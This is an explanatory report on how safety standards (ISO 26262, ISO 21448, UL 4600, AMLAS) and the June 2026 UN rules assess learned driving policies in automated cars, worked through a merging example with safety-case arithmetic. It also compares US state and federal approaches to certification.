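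IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Complying with the standard shows that a developer has considered the listed behaviours, but the regulator still has to judge, from the developer's evidence, whether the chosen limits are strict enough.

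## How do safety standards and regulators judge a learned driver?

Suppose a driverless car starts to merge into a gap, the driver behind speeds up to close it, and the two cars collide. A faulty radar may have made the gap look longer than it was, or every component may have worked and the learned policy misjudged the other driver. Different standards cover these two causes, and none of them sets a maximum crash rate for the policy's decisions. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists the four ISO editions in this table.

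| Standard | Edition | What it covers in the merge |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | A fault, such as a radar that reports too long a gap |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | A misjudgement by a policy that works as built |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Weaknesses that come from using a trained network |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design and testing of the whole automated system |
| UL 4600 | 2023 (third edition) | The overall argument that the car is safe enough |

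### ISO 26262 when nobody is driving

For the radar fault, engineers rate severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3. Suppose they choose S3 because the collision could kill, E4 because a city car merges on almost every trip, and C3 because hardly anyone could avert the crash. The result is ASIL D, the strictest integrity level. Lowering any one of these ratings by a step lowers the level by one, so C2 would give ASIL C.

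Controllability is the hardest of the ISO 26262 risk factors to rate for a driverless car. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that its classes assume an attentive driver who can react. In a merge, the other driver might still brake, but engineers can hardly count on the person who is closing the gap.

Shinde and colleagues propose two measures to supplement controllability. *Transferability* is the car's ability to hand over to a fallback system before a fault causes harm. Developers would have to state the conditions and use the lower confidence limit of the success rate. For example, if the fallback works in all of 100 trials, the 95% lower limit is 97%. Developers would also compare the fallback's designed performance with what it can achieve in a given scene, because a car designed to stop on the hard shoulder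 can't do so if the shoulder is blocked.

*Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate the car's next movement. Shinde and colleagues model an observer who weighs several possible manoeuvres against the car's whole observed path. This allows for drivers who remember that the car hesitated a few seconds ago. Both measures are proposals and are not part of ISO 26262.

A learned policy also breaks the traceability that ISO 26262 relies on. Engineers normally link each safety requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, then to the code and to the tests. In a hand-written planner, a reviewer can find the lines that abandon a merge when the car behind gets too close. A network with three million parameters, like GIGAFLOW's, has no identifiable group of weights that does this. Engineers can still link each requirement to tests, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026)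 describes as part of the standard's approach, but they can't review how the network fulfils it.

A safety filter around the policy avoids part of this problem because its code is conventional. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between sufficiently independent components, so they can put the strict requirement on the filter and a much weaker one on the network. This doesn't help if both rely on the same faulty radar.

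### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers harm that can occur when nothing in the car is broken, as when the policy merges in front of Tuesday's driver, who had twice sped up to close a gap. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) lists uncertainty in planning and in machine-learned models among the causes the standard addresses. Developers look for triggering conditions, circumstances in which a function that works as designed becomes dangerous. They then improve the function or restrict where the car may use it, and keep searching for conditions they don't yet know about.

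That search can miss hidden intentions. If developers describe their test scenarios only by positions and speeds, Monday's and Tuesday's drivers fall into the same scenario, and a policy that handles Monday's driver appears to handle both. A useful description has to include what the other driver did in the preceding seconds, or whether the simulated driver is willing to yield.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use artificial intelligence, with particular emphasis on data. With imitation learning, developers can check whether the recordings contain enough drivers who close gaps. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the policy generates its own training data. If the policy learns early to avoid tight gaps, it will rarely encounter drivers who close them again. Developers therefore have to examine the simulator and the reward as well as the data.

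UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a design or a set of tests.

### A safety case for the merge

A safety case starts with a claim narrow enough to examine. For example, the developer might claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk when it merges in front of another driver on dry city roads at up to 16 metres per second. The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

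| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks merges that leave too little room | Proof of the safe distance, tests of the filter's code | Other drivers accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² before they brake |
| The car measures the gap and the other car's speed accurately | Recordings whose contents are known | The recordings resemble the roads where the car will drive |
| If a driver exceeds the limit, the car moves back in time | Simulation and track tests | Simulated drivers close gaps as real ones do |

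In the earlier merge at 16 metres per second, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety required 41.5 metres between the ego vehicle and the driver behind it. If that driver accelerates at 3 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 2, the required distance rises to 46.6 metres, so a merge that the filter approved could be five metres short. Under IEEE 2846, the developer is responsible for justifying the assumed acceleration.

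Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than a crash rate. If no driver exceeds the limit in 30,000 recorded merges, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one such driver in 10,000 merges. If the car also fails to move back in time for one in 1,000 such drivers in simulation, multiplying the two rates gives one collision in ten million merges. Confirming that rate directly would take 30 million merges without a collision.

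The multiplication can give the wrong collision rate if the simulator treats traffic as Markov in positions and speeds. Such a simulator does not model the fact that a driver who has just accelerated hard is more likely than most to keep accelerating when the ego vehicle moves back. If the car fails with one in ten of these drivers, the calculated collision rate is a hundred times too low.

The developer also has to decide in advance when to revisit the argument. If the fleet completes 100,000 merges, about ten drivers should exceed the acceleration limit at a rate of one in 10,000. A count of 20 or more would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so it would be a sensible trigger for revision. UL 4600 calls measures of this kind safety performance indicators. Other triggers could be a new software release, a move to a city with different driving habits, or a near miss that the argument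 did not cover.

### Assurance methods for reinforcement learning

AMLAS, from the University of York, is the best-known method for building such an argument around a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a development process with reusable patterns for the safety case. The process's six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence for a corresponding part of the argument.

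In the merge, developers using AMLAS would turn the system's requirement to avoid a collision into requirements on the network. One might be that the network never proposes a merge when the car behind is closing the gap faster than some limit. The developers would then justify the training data, show that the trained network meets the requirement and verify it on separate data.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains that AMLAS was designed for supervised learning and does not directly apply to reinforcement learning. Its adaptation of AMLAS, called AMLAS-RL, builds the safety argument iteratively. The paper also argues that safe reinforcement learning, which adds safety constraints to training, does not provide systematic assurance over the component's whole life.

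The AMLAS-RL example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding. Arguing that a merge is safe would also require evidence that the simulated drivers react realistically, which an argument pattern can't supply. Following the process helps reviewers see what evidence is missing, but it doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Reviewers still have to judge whether a million simulated merges are enough.

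*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends these patterns to newer driving models that combine vision, language and action, and cites an earlier safety case for a reinforcement-learned component of a small research vehicle. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle that ties the safety argument to the car's requirements. This should make a missing assumption cheaper to fix than if the developer wrote the safety case after the car was finished.

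### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two closely related texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

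Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. According to the United Nations (2026) depositary notice of 30 July 2026, it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it would take roughly one month.

The rules require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities it uses to control safety from development until the cars leave service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft global regulation, explains that this system includes regular independent audits. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the car is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it is meant for.

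Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers that rely on simulation have to show that it is credible and that they understand its limits. For the merge, this could mean comparing how often simulated and recorded drivers close a gap, and how hard they accelerate when they do. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. These requirements address the objection Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised in 2017, that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the policy itself, but they do not make the validation easier.

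Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. It must also update its hazard analysis with what it learns. Such monitoring could reveal problems that don't appear in crash counts, like Waymo's school-bus violations, if the reporting criteria include them. Each car must also store data about its automated driving for later investigation.

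### What the rules require around other drivers

Regulation No. 185 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The draft global regulation that Sidley analysed provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. This rule resembles Mobileye's idea of a car that never causes an accident, but the draft has no formulas for determining who caused one.

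An accompanying guidance document, which creates no new obligations, explains how to apply these requirements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises several proposals for it that bear on the merge:

- The rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but joining a road from a ramp is normal even if other drivers have to adjust their speed.
- Tests should include a sufficiently broad range of the behaviour that other road users show in the places where the car will operate.
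- If the car collides during approval testing, the manufacturer must analyse why. If the automated system helped to cause the crash, the manufacturer must show how it has dealt with the causes.
- Manufacturers can measure how well their tests cover the driving task by environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rules. No single one of these is enough.

The ego vehicle may therefore expect the driver behind to make room, within reason. None of the proposals specifies how hard that driver might accelerate instead, or requires test drivers to have hidden intentions or a memory of earlier events. A manufacturer could include such drivers as part of a "sufficiently broad range", and an assessor could ask for them, but either might overlook them.

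Regulators have also argued about who counts as another road user. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether including animals in the definition would require a car to respond to insects. The working group agreed to discuss the definition further in July.

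### When the software changes

Approval applies to a type of vehicle, but a vehicle's software may change every few weeks. UN Regulation No. 156 therefore requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. They must know which software each approved vehicle runs and assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they must get an extension or a new approval from the authority. *Governable Individuals* (2026) reports that the regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) cites a June 2026 proposal to amend it.

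The manufacturer's assessment is difficult when the updated component is a learned policy. Retraining can change every weight in the network, even if the developers only wanted to improve how it handles one kind of merge. Engineers assessing Waymo's August 2025 change to intention prediction, for example, might easily have listed merging and junctions as affected behaviours and left out school buses. Andreasyan and colleagues note that every update requires validating the system again, looking for behaviour that has become worse and renewing the evidence.

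The UN rules don't settle how much of this work each update requires. The group that drafted them has listed "system updates and thresholds" as a future topic. It plans at least two rounds of amendments, and according to GlobalAutoRegs the final drafts are due by January 2029.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal authority approves the vehicles before sale. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems. A car can therefore meet all of them and still have a driving policy that merges into closing gaps. Federal oversight of the driving policy mostly begins after deployment, through mandatory crash reports, defect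 investigations and recalls.

The states decide whether a driverless car may operate, and their requirements differ widely. Ahsan and colleagues compared ten jurisdictions as they stood in January 2026:

| Approach | Examples | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Georgia, North Carolina | Registration, insurance, compliance with federal standards and traffic law |
| Self-certification to the state | Arizona, Washington | The same, plus a plan for dealing with the police, and reporting |
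| Permit before operation | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | The same, plus a review by a public authority |

Permit requirements also vary widely. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment, and a second agency must license any passenger service. Texas has required authorisation since September 2025 but asks for far less detail. The District of Columbia still required a human safety driver.

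The United States helped draft the UN rules, but their adoption doesn't change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country follows its own process and gives written notice if it can't incorporate the text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into federal regulations. It would fit poorly there because federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

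### Rules without pass marks

The UN rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, as the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). Supporters value this because the same rules can apply to a hand-written planner, an end-to-end network or a learned policy behind a filter. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises the rules as strictly technology-neutral. CLEPA represents car-parts suppliers, who helped write the rules and hope to sell many of those technologies. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), also welcomes this neutrality and expects the rules to prevent fragmented national approaches.

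The main objection is that the result depends on how the assessor models a competent and careful driver. Suppose the car under test must move back within 0.8 seconds during a simulated merge to avoid a driver who is closing the gap, but it takes one second and collides. If the modelled driver reacts in 0.6 seconds, the car fails. If the modelled driver takes 1.2 seconds, the assessor may conclude that even a careful driver would have crashed, and pass the car.

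Authorities already interpret the phrase differently. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes an assessment based on the framework British driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a higher benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the UN guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach is assumed to be better. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, argue that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to have the same expectations.

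The British government decided against a numerical pass mark for crashes because early fleets are too small to produce statistically significant results, and crash figures become available only after it has authorised the cars. Fixed test scenarios would be easier to apply, but developers could train their policies to do well on them, just as policies trained in a benchmark's own traffic do well on that benchmark.

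Regulators could instead set numerical requirements for the assumptions in a safety case. They could ask for the measured share of drivers who accelerate harder than the filter allows for, with a confidence limit and a count that triggers revision. Developers could still choose their own design, and different assessors could check the same number. Someone would still have to judge which assumptions matter and how much risk is acceptable. A draft of ISO technical specification 5083 has a clause on defining criteria for acceptable risk.

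Some jurisdictions combine the two approaches. The European Union's existing approval rules supplement performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's own evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk (EUR-Lex). China based its national standard, GB 44721:2026, on the draft UN text but added more detailed provisions. The standard becomes mandatory for new types of vehicle on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs).
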